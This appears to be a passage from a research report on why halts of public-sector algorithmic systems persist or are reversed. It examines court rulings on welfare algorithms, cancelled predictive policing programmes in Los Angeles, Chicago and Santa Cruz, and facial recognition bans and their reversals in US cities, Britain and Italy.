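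Neither 18 nor 25 percent is a reliable estimate of the true share, because twelve systems are very few. Even if they were a random sample, which they are not, the true share could be anywhere from about 9 to 53 percent. All three ethical cases also had development problems, and one of the three respondents reported only a general unease about AI. The survey therefore contains no clear case of an organisation giving up a working system on ethical grounds alone.

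The study can't show how often halts lapse, because Chappidi and Singh removed systems that they knew had come back. They excluded 52 of the 143 candidates, but some of those were incidents that didn't involve an AI system, so we can't use that total to calculate how often systems returned. The 91 remaining cases can't be evidence that halts last, since a system had to stay abandoned to be included. Malta's "Safe City" video surveillance programme illustrates the problem, because the government stopped it and then, years later, appointed a new board to oversee it.

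Many survey respondents expected their organisations to revisit the abandoned project, for example if they had "more time" or "better employee bandwidth". Three had found it cheaper or easier to outsource the work or buy an existing tool. These halts put off a project or changed its supplier, so they provide little evidence about restraint.

### Halts won in court

Lawsuits give better evidence of why a system was stopped, because judges have to explain their decisions. The clearest case is SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. Civil rights groups sued, and in February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the law governing SyRI violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). Catching more fraudsters would not have answered that objection. But because the ruling was against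 the law, the government could try again with a new law that protected privacy better.

In Idaho, poor performance was the legal objection. The state used software to set yearly care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. According to the *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, the state started building the tool with 3,512 records, including one that put a single person's budget at $24 million, but only 733 were usable. The state never checked how many people received too little. Before it abolished human reviews of the tool's figures, reviewers had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. The court concluded that the tool was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated the right to due process.

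That ruling took four years. The plaintiffs had to find out how the tool worked, and the state fought them on every issue, including in an appeal over how it explained the cuts. The judge awarded their lawyers about $400,000 in fees. But he had frozen the cuts much earlier, first for the people who sued and later for everyone in the programme.

Agreeing on a successor has taken even longer. A 2016 settlement required the state to develop a new system, but ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* says that the state still had no fair system in 2024, when the court appointed an official to speed up the process. By then the state had missed deadlines in 2020 and 2022, and the court had stopped it from keeping the manual for a proposed replacement secret. In September 2025 the state was still choosing an assessment tool, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*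 (2025).

The Arkansas court objected to something much easier to fix, the state's failure to give the public proper notice of a change in how it allocated home care. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm, in place of nurses' judgement, to decide how many hours of care disabled people would get. People who sued said that it had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, as Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) records. The chronology in Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* shows that the court protected the seven plaintiffs within two weeks of their lawsuit in January 2017, but took until May 2018 to bar the state from using the algorithm on anyone. The size of the cuts was not a reason for the ban, and the state could use the algorithm again once it had re-adopted the rule by the correct procedure.

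The state met the court's condition by holding five public hearings and adopting a new rule. The judge lifted the ban in October 2018, less than five months after imposing it, and the system restarted. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order* adds that the state switched to a different method in January 2019. By April, about 30 people whom the state had removed from the programme under the new method had contacted Legal Aid, which was behind the lawsuit. Johnson and colleagues count the algorithm as abandoned after a court defeat, but the state retired it after the court had allowed it back. The plaintiffs' own objection, that people were losing care they needed, went unanswered.

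Very few people received compensation. In a separate lawsuit, three people who had lost their care for months while they appealed received $120,000 each, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

Both courts could refuse a restart, so that power alone doesn't explain why Idaho's halt has lasted much longer. Idaho had a harder condition to meet, and it also had an easier fallback, since people could keep their old budgets. Arkansas argued that without the algorithm it had no way to assess anyone. Legal Aid replied that nurses could use their judgement again, but a federal official rejected this, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. By the time the ban ended, almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 people were overdue for reassessment. The comparison gives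 the authority view some support, provided the condition for restarting addresses the real objection. It also fits the sceptical view that halts last when stopping causes little disruption.

### Evidence that would settle the question

To know whether an objection caused a halt, researchers would have to estimate what the organisation would have done without it. Internal records from before the criticism became public would help most, especially test results, running costs and any plans to cancel. If managers had already decided to drop a system, later critics deserve little credit. Such records may be sparse, since most of Chappidi and Singh's respondents said their organisations had no formal process for deciding whether to build a system or abandon it.

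Researchers would also need a full list of systems, including those that nobody stopped. Redden and colleagues recommend that governments keep public registers, as Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York do. With good registers, researchers could compare systems that attracted campaigns with others that had similar error rates and costs but attracted none. Campaigners probably pick the worst systems, which would otherwise make their campaigns look more effective than they are.

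The timing of a decision can help show why a system was stopped. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool for predicting child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a critical story about such tools. Two weeks later, the department decided to stop using its tool. The tool is unlikely to have suddenly got worse in those two weeks, so publicity was probably the trigger, but the timing can't show whether officials were worried about fairness or about embarrassment.

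To test the precedent view, researchers would also have to measure what each organisation lost by stopping its system, such as savings or accuracy, and then follow every halted system for several years, including those that were later restarted.

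## Predictive policing: cancelled programmes and what replaced them

Police in Los Angeles, Chicago and Santa Cruz, California, gave up crime forecasting between 2017 and 2020. Researchers and auditors had already studied several of the programmes, so there is some evidence of what the police lost by stopping, which is missing for most other halted AI systems.

### How the forecasts worked

PredPol forecast where crimes would happen. As Mohler, Short and colleagues explain in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), the software divided a police district into squares of 150 by 150 metres, roughly a city block. It then estimated the crime rate in each square *n* at time *t*:

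λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's usual crime rate. The sum adds extra risk for each earlier crime in the square, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. On average one crime sets off θ more, and ω controls how quickly the extra risk fades. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks. Every morning the software refitted the model to the past year's crime reports and mapped the 20 highest-scoring squares for each shift. Officers visited these "boxes" when they had no calls to answer.

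Chicago's Strategic Subject List forecast which people would be involved in a shooting, as victim or attacker. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version, which used records of who had been arrested together. A person's score rose with the number of their fellow arrestees, and of those people's own fellow arrestees, who had later become homicide victims. Later versions relied on the person's own record, including arrests for violence and age at the latest arrest. The police scored everyone they had arrested in the previous four years, even for minor offences, but not people who had been shot and never arrested. By July 2018 they had scored 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

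Los Angeles's Operation LASER targeted both places and people, with much less automation. Crime analysts drew its zones by hand on maps of past gun crime. They also added up points for individuals: five each for gang membership, parole or probation status, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on record, plus one for each "quality police contact" in the past two years. Each police area was supposed to list its 12 highest scorers. But the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General found in its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) that some areas chose people on officers' informal recommendations, and that 112 of the 637 people in the database had no points.

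Critics mainly objected that such systems' forecasts affect the data used to make later forecasts. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police have patrolled one more heavily and so recorded more offences there. The software directs more officers to that neighbourhood, they record still more offences, and its score rises again. The forecasts therefore partly reflect where police have patrolled.

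PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the software never used arrests or drug offences, only crimes with a clear victim, such as car theft, as KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* reports. This is a fairly good answer, since people usually report a stolen car whether or not an officer is nearby, but it doesn't hold where residents distrust the police and report less. The feedback can also work in reverse: if patrols prevent thefts, the square's score falls and officers leave, even though the risk may return once they have gone. Mohler and colleagues acknowledged that their model did not account for police intervention.

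The objection is stronger against lists of people. LASER's bulletins encouraged officers to seek out the people listed, and a recorded contact could add another point to a person's score. In Chicago, arrests raised a person's score whether or not a court later convicted them.

### What the police stood to lose

The best evidence for PredPol is the trial by Mohler and colleagues, which covered 510 days in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, the software and a human analyst separately mapped likely crime spots, and officers were randomly assigned one of the two maps without being told which kind it was. To measure accuracy without the effect of patrols, the researchers also checked each map on days when officers did not use it. On such days in the Southwest division, the software's spots captured 4.7 percent of burglaries and vehicle crimes, compared with 2.1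 percent for the analyst's. Randomly chosen spots would have captured about 1 percent.

The trial's headline result, a 7.4 percent fall in crime, is less secure. It comes from comparing days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less. On days when officers used the software's map, each extra 1,000 minutes in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this meant 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had about 58. But the trial randomised only which map officers used, not how long they spent in the boxes. On busy days, there may have been more crime and less time for these patrols, which would make them look more effective than they were.

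The estimated effect was about half as large on the analyst's days and not statistically significant. This difference does not prove the software was better at preventing crime, because it is smaller than its standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance. In the Foothill division, where each map was used for 62 days, there were 346 crimes on the software's days and 347 on the analyst's. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

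Five of its seven authors had ties to PredPol, two as co-founders and three as advisers, and the other two worked for police forces that took part. Saunders and colleagues mention that researchers with no ties to PredPol ran a separate trial of place-based forecasting and found no reduction in property crime.

A later check in Plainfield, New Jersey, produced much worse results for the software. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that its journalists excluded boxes that officers had visited, since a visit might have prevented the crime. Only Plainfield had supplied enough patrol records for this. The journalists checked 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018, according to Wired's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023). Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate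 below half a percent, as Thomas notes in *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures* (2024).

This figure and the 4.7 percent from Los Angeles measure different things. The Markup counted the share of boxes that had a crime, while Mohler and colleagues counted the share of crimes that fell in a box. By The Markup's method, the software would have scored only about 1 percent in Southwest, or 46 crimes in 4,680 boxes. Crime on a single block during a single shift is so rare that a forecast can be nearly five times better than chance and still be wrong 99 percent of the time. Whether such a forecast is useful depends on what officers would otherwise do with their time.

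In Chicago, Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compared the 426 people on the first list, from March 2013, with similar people who weren't on it. Over the following year, those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this figure is based on only nine people. The researchers suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year had been on it. Homicides in the city were already falling before the list was introduced, and they continued to fall afterwards.

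This may be a failure of the police rather than of the forecast, because commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names. In more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers observed at police management meetings, nobody mentioned the list. The study also tested only the first version of the list, and the police were using the fifth by the time the study was published. The developers said that 29 percent of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If so, the forecasts had become much more accurate, but nobody had shown that using them prevented any shootings.

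LASER's benefits were just as uncertain. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell 5 percent inside its zones and 4 percent outside them. The Los Angeles inspector general warned against drawing strong conclusions from the figures, partly because up to a third of the recorded patrol time came from cars parked at police stations inside the zones.

### Why the programmes ended

LASER is the clearest case of police responding to objections. In July 2018, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) spoke at a special meeting of the city's Police Commission, a civilian oversight board. The department stopped using the list of people the next month, although the public didn't find out until March 2019. In a review that March, the inspector general recommended written rules, a right of appeal and better data, but did not recommend cancelling the programme.

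The department cancelled it anyway in April, the day after commissioners questioned whether such programmes worked. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019) reports that the department's spokesman called the data "inconsistent" and said police leaders recognised the concerns of commissioners and the public. Weak performance and outside pressure both seem to have contributed, as with Michigan's benefit-fraud software.

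The department kept using PredPol after that meeting. Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* reports that when one commissioner asked why the department couldn't pause it during the review, Chief Michel Moore answered that losing it would put officers at a disadvantage. The department also kept it after 450 academics signed a letter in October 2019 rejecting the thinking behind the software. In a memo dated 15 April 2020, Moore ended its use immediately, citing the pandemic and a freeze on new contracts. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition told BuzzFeed News that the real cause was "the organizing that was done".

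Moore spoke of projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020), so the department may have been facing a new bill, even though PredPol was supplying the software free in March 2019. A year of criticism before the budget crisis had not ended the programme, so most likely the crisis decided the timing and the criticism made PredPol easy to cut. The law professor Andrew Ferguson took much the same view when he spoke to KQED.

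Chicago's list ended with its funding. The police had received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it, and in January 2019 they still had no plan for keeping it going without federal money. When they told the inspector general in August that the programme would close, they didn't have their own copy of the algorithm, which was still with the Illinois Institute of Technology. The grant period ended on 30 September, and the police shut the programme down on 1 November. The public learned of this from the inspector general's advisory in January 2020.

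The advisory setting out the inspector general's concerns came almost three months after the list ended, although Thomas says the list ended after the inspector general raised them. The police already knew when the list ended that the office was investigating, and ACLU of Illinois also points to years of public criticism. Either could have discouraged the police from seeking more money. There were good reasons to stop. The scores had not been updated for nearly two and a half years, and one district commander thought about 95 percent of the people on the list were gang members or associates, when police records identified 16 percent as confirmed members.

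Santa Cruz had used PredPol since a pilot in 2011. Andy Mills imposed a moratorium when he became police chief in 2017, and later said that officers had used the forecasts purely for enforcement and that this had set officers against residents. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the city council voted unanimously to turn the moratorium into a ban.

To lift its ban on predictive policing, Santa Cruz would have to pass new legislation and find that the technology cannot perpetuate bias, according to ACLU lawyer Matt Cagle in the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*. The rule is formally a moratorium because it sets conditions for lifting it, but it works like a ban because one of those conditions is a new law.

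PredPol supported the ordinance. MacDonald said he was confident that the software was not racially biased and therefore already met the city's conditions. A follow-up to the Los Angeles trial gave his claim some support, finding no significant difference in the share of minority residents among those arrested when police used the software. But the trial compared the software with human analysts, so any bias that both shared might not have shown up.

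Mills described the condition differently, supporting a ban until the technology could be "peer reviewed and scientifically proven". PredPol could have cited its own trial as peer-reviewed proof, even though that trial was not designed to rule out racial bias. The wording was vague, but this mattered less because neither the company nor the police could decide that the condition had been met. If the police chief had kept that power, a successor to Mills could have accepted MacDonald's argument and brought the software back without a vote.

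Elsewhere, many departments dropped forecasting because it was of little use. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, lists several. Mountain View, California, spent more than $60,000 on PredPol between 2013 and 2018 and got "mixed" results. Rio Rancho, New Mexico, said the software gave officers no new information, and Palo Alto said it hadn't helped to solve crime. These departments sacrificed nothing by stopping, so their decisions don't support the precedent view. The same list includes bans in Oakland, Pittsburgh and New Orleans, whose ordinance also covered facial recognition.

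### What came afterwards

When LASER ended, the Los Angeles police department said it still planned to use data tools, and Moore wanted to keep analysing crime hotspots. The department had already told the inspector general about a new approach called "precision policing", which combines intensive crime analysis with work alongside residents. In 2021, Bhuiyan's Guardian article *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry* reported that a new effort shared many of the old programmes' flaws.

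The company also stayed in business. It renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, at least eight months after Los Angeles dropped its software. Johnson and colleagues incorrectly put the gap at one month. According to Thomas, it sold part of its operations in late 2023 to SoundThinking, the company behind the gunfire detector ShotSpotter.

| Halt | What prompted it | Condition for return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
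| LASER, Los Angeles, 2018–19 | Protests, a critical review and poor data | None | Probably replaced |
| Strategic Subject List, Chicago, 2019 | End of a federal grant | None | Lasted, as far as is known |
| PredPol, Los Angeles, 2020 | Budget freeze, after years of protest | None | Probably replaced |
| PredPol, Santa Cruz, 2017 and 2020 | A new chief's approach, then concern about racial bias | New law and a finding that the technology cannot perpetuate bias | Lasted, with no reported repeal |

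The classification of Los Angeles includes "probably" because a department that studies crime maps has not necessarily bought another forecasting system. Analysts were drawing such maps before PredPol arrived. Going back to analysts answers an objection to the software, but it may not answer an objection to sending officers wherever past records pointed, because analysts can create the same feedback loop. Chicago's classification is uncertain because the police told the inspector general that they might build similar models in future, and nothing in the way the list ended would stop them.

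Objections clearly contributed to the halts in Santa Cruz and to the end of LASER, but neither department gave up a tool that was known to work. Santa Cruz's police had already gone without forecasts for three years when the council voted. Moore did believe that PredPol was valuable, and he kept it until money ran short. This fits the sceptical view better than the precedent view, since every department could return to ordinary patrol planning with little loss. Santa Cruz modestly supports the authority view, because it is the only one of the four cases in which the police cannot restart the system themselves. But Chicago's list also seems to have stayed off without such a barrier, so the council's power may not be what has kept forecasting out of Santa Cruz.

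The EU has gone further than any of these cities, though only for forecasts about people. Article 5 of the AI Act forbids systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban has applied since February 2025. A European version of Chicago's list would probably be illegal if police relied on the score alone, but they may still use scores to support a human judgement already based on facts linked to a crime. As Thomas points out, the ban also doesn't cover place-based systems, which many European forces use, and the Act exempts national security.

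A US policy of March 2024 required federal agencies to test predictive policing tools independently, but it did not cover the state and local departments that do most of the policing. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025. In the UK, at least 14 police forces had used or considered forecasting by 2021, and 17 civil society groups called for a ban in June 2024. In August 2025 the government instead announced plans for a map, due to be running by 2030, that would use AI to predict where crime will happen across England and Wales.

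## Facial recognition bans: which lasted and which were reversed

Many of the halts on police facial recognition are laws that only a vote can undo, whereas most police departments that gave up crime forecasting could have resumed it without anyone's approval. Facial recognition is therefore a better test of whether a halt outlasts the anger behind it. San Francisco passed the first US ban in May 2019, and many others followed in 2020, during the George Floyd protests. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to stop police from using the technology, according to a trade-group count that MacMillan (2024) cited in the Washington Post.

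Some bans passed as part of broader police reforms. Austin, Texas, adopted its ban in June 2020, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants. "The outcry was so great in that moment," a local campaigner told MacMillan. If public outcry got the bans passed, they should have become easier to reverse once it faded and voters worried more about crime.

### What people objected to

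Facial recognition software can miss someone who is in its database or match a face to the wrong person. Critics worried most about wrong matches, which can put innocent people under suspicion. The 2018 Gender Shades audit drew attention to racial gaps in the accuracy of commercial face-analysis software, and a 2019 US government study found that facial recognition was less accurate for people of colour. Jackson, Mississippi, gave this as a reason for its ban.

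In *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022), the Security Industry Association, the trade group that counted the bans, cited newer tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in which the leading products were 98 to 99 percent accurate and the best showed "undetectable" differences between demographic groups. These results are reassuring for the best software working on clear photographs, but police don't always have either. In December 2025 the UK government published tests of the software that British police use to search their national database. At one setting, it produced false matches for 0.04 percent of white people, 4 percent of Asian people and 5.5 percent of Black people.

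An accurate system can also produce mostly false alerts when it scans a crowd. Suppose a camera wrongly flags one passer-by in 10,000. On a street that 50,000 people use in a day, it would raise about five false alarms. Even if it also correctly flagged two wanted people, most of the alerts would be wrong.

By May 2024, US police were known to have wrongfully arrested at least seven people after a facial recognition match, six of them Black. By June 2026 the known total was over a dozen, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. That is a small number compared with how often police use the software. New York City's police alone ran more than 22,000 searches between 2016 and 2019, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. But the true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, since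 police reports rarely mention the software and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it.

More accurate software can resolve complaints about errors, but it strengthens the objection to mass surveillance, which is that the police shouldn't be able to identify everyone on a street. In ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, the coalition behind the city's law called face surveillance "incompatible with a healthy democracy".

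### What the bans cost the police

Police and industry say that bans leave crimes unsolved. According to the Security Industry Association, police sergeant David Barnes told a New Orleans hearing in July 2022 that detectives had a picture of a suspected serial rapist, but the city's ban stopped them from running it through facial recognition. They identified him much later from DNA, after another abduction and rape. Facial recognition can also clear people. In Virginia, before that state's ban, an eyewitness linked someone to a gang assault, and the technology helped to show that the person had been in jail elsewhere at the time.

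Shaun Ferguson, who led the New Orleans police in 2020, compared a facial recognition match to a tip from someone who has seen a photograph in the news, since members of the public also misidentify people. The comparison is fair if officers then look for independent evidence, but it is less convincing about the risk of error. Someone giving a tip considers only people they have seen, while the software may search millions of faces, and a larger database is more likely to contain an innocent lookalike.

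Individual cases can't show how a ban affects crime overall, and nobody seems to have published a study that isolates the effect. The closest is a study of 268 US cities from 1997 to 2020, in which Thaddeus Johnson of Georgia State University and his co-authors compared changes in violent crime where police had started using facial recognition with changes where they had not. Adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, and the researchers found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. This design controls for fixed differences between cities, but it can't fully account for other changes at the same time, such as more cameras or more detectives. Banning the software also might not reverse any effects of adopting it.

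Homicides in New Orleans rose 67 percent over two years, according to *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022), but that period began before the city banned facial recognition. After the city lifted the ban, police records showed only one arrest from approved searches between October 2022 and the spring of 2025, according to *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (The Washington Post, 2025). Violent crime was at historic lows by then, and one arrest can't explain much of that fall, so losing the same kind of search probably explains little of the earlier rise. The comparison is imperfect because police were also getting live alerts outside the approved process.

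### The reversals

New Orleans passed its ban in December 2020 by six votes to one. A month earlier, a local news site had revealed that police were using facial recognition through the FBI and the state police, after years of denials. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020) reports that the council weakened the original bill, which would have set approval and reporting rules for all the city's surveillance.

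The ban's supporters wanted different things from it, and a good policy might satisfy Councilman Jason Williams but not Marvin Arnold of Eye on Surveillance, the group that had helped draft the bill. Williams, who had worked on the bill with campaigners, was among those who argued for a ban at least until the city had a comprehensive policy or the technology became more reliable and less biased. Arnold thought that waiting for a fix missed the point, because he traced the errors to racism in the society that produced the software.

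New Orleans' ban lasted 19 months. By mid-2022 the city led the country in murders, and the mayor, the police and several civic groups wanted the technology back. EPIC (2022), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that argued facial recognition had no demonstrated effect on crime. In July the council voted 4–2 to let police request searches when investigating violent crimes (POLICE Magazine, 2022). Two weeks later it unanimously added safeguards but left out the strictest one in the draft, which required a judge to approve each request. The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) explains that the judges had objected, saying they needed to understand the technology better first.

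Under the new rules, a match alone could not justify an arrest, which partly addressed the concern about wrongful arrests. But the ban had set no condition for using the software again, and the council did not wait for proof that it had become fairer. The ban therefore lapsed, though the police got back a more restricted tool than they had before.

Virginia also replaced its ban with rules after only a year. From July 2021, local police could not use facial recognition unless the legislature expressly allowed it, which it did from July 2022. Dave linked the retreat from bans to rising crime and increased lobbying by developers. Clearview AI, whose software searches billions of pictures from social media and other websites, was among the companies that lobbied in Virginia.

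Of the US reversals, Virginia's comes closest to a restart. The new law allows only software that has scored at least 98 percent for "true positives" in NIST's tests, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The 98 percent requirement is less protective than it sounds, because it measures how often the software finds the right person when that person is in the database, but not how often it suggests an innocent person when the right one is missing. The requirement on demographic groups addresses the original objection more directly. Virginia also barred police from using the software for surveillance and from making arrests based on a match alone.

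In January 2020, California began barring police from using facial recognition with body cameras. The law had a sunset clause, and it expired three years later because a bill to extend the ban failed in 2022. Opponents of the ban only had to block that bill, whereas in New Orleans they had to win a vote to change the law.

Vermont changed its ban the least. Its 2020 law bars police from using facial recognition until the legislature authorises it, and in 2021 lawmakers made an exception for investigations into child sexual exploitation. Supporters of a ban would probably find that use the hardest to oppose, so allowing it may have helped preserve the rest of the ban.

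### The bans still in force

San Francisco's ban is still law, but the rules around it have weakened. In March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which loosened controls on police cameras and drones. In 2025 there was a proposal to change the wider surveillance law (48 Hills, *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance*, 2025). In July 2026 the city's supervisors voted 7–4 for a 362-page revision of the city code that changed some reporting requirements, including on surveillance, according to Mission Local (2026).

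In mid-2026, 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* described San Francisco's ban as "undercut into ineffectuality". Whether that is right depends on the objection. City police still can't legally run a face search, which deals with most of the worry about wrong matches. But for people who objected to the police tracking people in public, the city has partly replaced the banned system with drones, number-plate cameras and a $10 million control centre. A police audit in May 2026 found nearly 300 improper searches of the number-plate database in a year.

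Boston's council banned city departments from using facial recognition in June 2020. That September, Portland, Oregon, passed a broader ban that also covers private businesses open to the public. Anyone a business scans illegally can sue it for $1,000 a day. Reportedly, neither city has repealed its ban, and campaigners in New York were still citing both in November 2026. Portland kept its ban even though homicides there reached record levels in 2021 and 2022, so a rise in murders doesn't always lead a city to lift its ban.

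New York's Lockport school district switched on a facial recognition system in January 2020. Later that year, state lawmakers imposed a moratorium on the technology in schools and ordered a study. The study found in 2023 that the risks might outweigh the benefits, and that September the state's education commissioner prohibited schools from buying or using the technology. No reversal has been reported. A school district can't overturn the order, but a later commissioner could, which may be why campaigners were still supporting a state bill on schools in late 2026.

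Opposition has also led to new halts and proposals since the 2020 protests. *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present* (Blake, 2026) reports that Milwaukee's police no longer use facial recognition, although cases that involved past searches are still in the courts. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the New York City mayor's administration and most of the council backed a bill to stop businesses in the city from scanning customers' faces. The owner of Madison Square Garden had used the technology to keep out lawyers involved in lawsuits against the venue.

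### How police got round the bans

A city's ban doesn't bind police in neighboring towns. When The Markup (2021) reviewed 17 bans, it found police who said they could still use the technology. Pittsburgh councilman Ricky Burgess had warned colleagues that their 2020 ban was "window dressing" because the city's police could access facial recognition through the state.

MacMillan found that San Francisco police asked outside agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches between 2019 and 2023 and got no matches. A police spokesman said the requests broke the law, but the department faced no consequences from the city. If the department had searched as often per resident as New York's police did before San Francisco's ban, it would have run roughly 2,000 searches in four years. So the ban seems to have greatly reduced use, unless most requests went unrecorded.

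San Francisco police may have got around the city's facial recognition ban informally. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, said they circulated pictures of suspects to neighbouring forces, which could run a facial recognition search and send back a name without a formal request. The police called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) allows a department to receive such information if it did not ask for it and records the fact in its annual report. Those records could look the same whether a tip was unsolicited or officers had quietly arranged it.

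The law is also hard to enforce after a violation. Anyone affected can sue, but must first give the city 30 days to correct the violation, and a search may take only minutes. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that the campaign group Secure Justice sued in 2024. The case was still running in mid-2026. The five known requests came to light in an annual report that the police had to send to the supervisors, so weaker reporting rules could make evasion harder to detect even if the ban stayed the same.

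Austin tried harder to close this gap by also forbidding city employees to use information obtained from facial recognition, except in emergencies with the city manager's approval. Its police still received results from at least 13 searches, at least six of which they had explicitly requested. Most of the results came from one officer in the suburb of Leander who had access to Clearview. "That's him! Thank you very much," one Austin officer replied. The department said that neither it nor the city had authorised the searches.

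### Live alerts in New Orleans

New Orleans had the widest gap between rules and practice. The 2022 rules required police to send a still image to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Police also had to report each search to the council. Investigators complained that the process took too long and often produced nothing.

From early 2023, some officers instead received live alerts on their phones from Project NOLA, a non-profit run by former policeman Bryan Lagarde. Its network has about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches. At least 200 used facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist that Lagarde controlled. Project NOLA claims that the cameras helped with at least 34 arrests, compared with one from approved searches. The Washington Post found that at least four people arrested this way faced only non-violent charges,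 and that the police had left all these cases out of their reports to the council.

Jason Williams, who had championed the ban as a councilman, was district attorney when the alerts became public in May 2025. He defended them, comparing Lagarde to a resident who looks out of her window and reports a crime. But police sometimes asked for help. In one case, a detective sent Lagarde pictures of a man who had snatched a phone. Project NOLA used facial recognition to find a possible name and later alerted police when the man walked past its cameras. A police sergeant said the detective had asked only for video.

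The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 and asked the council to loosen the rules. Ordinance 35,137 would have authorised Project NOLA's live system (Agaro, *Project Dystopia*, 2025). The council postponed its discussion several times. Oliver Thomas, a councilman who was running for mayor and had co-written the proposal, withdrew it on 21 August. His campaign said it needed "further study on impacts" (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). Opponents expected it to return, but Stanley wrote in April 2026 that the council had ultimately refused to pass a law endorsing the system (*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*).

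The refusal did not clearly end the practice. A privacy researcher obtained emails showing that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025. The police dismissed his complaints, saying that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley, of the ACLU, assumes that the practice continued into 2026 but acknowledges having no proof.

Stanley also describes restraint that lasted much longer. Police in Tampa, Florida, tried live facial recognition in 2001 and failed to identify anyone from their database. Apart from three small jurisdictions, he knows of no attempt to introduce it in another US city until Project NOLA. He says Chicago and Detroit bought similar technology but never turned it on, because they realised how much opposition it would cause. If he is right, those two cities are better evidence for the precedent view than many of the bans,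 since they had already paid for the tool.

### Britain, Italy and the EU

In Britain, a court ruling against live facial recognition left the police a way to resume using it. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff while he was there. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. It found that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. But the judges did not find the scanning itself disproportionate. The force could therefore meet their objections with better policies and tests, much as Arkansas could bring back its care algorithm by following the correct procedure. South Wales Police restarted live scanning in 2022.

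Other forces expanded their use too. London's police now park camera vans in busy areas and stop people who seem to match a watchlist. The city says this has never led to a false arrest, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that it treats everyone as a potential suspect. In August 2025 the government announced ten new vans for seven forces elsewhere, and in January 2026 it set out plans for 50. Councils across England are also using facial recognition more, and in September they called for more regulation (Peters, 2026, *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout*).

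In December 2021, Italy's parliament imposed a moratorium on video surveillance with facial recognition in public places, covering both businesses and public bodies. It was due to end in December 2023, but lawmakers extended it at least once, to the end of 2025. California's ban also had a sunset clause and was not renewed. Italy's moratorium may have been easier to renew because it exempted the courts and let the police use the technology with the data protection authority's approval.

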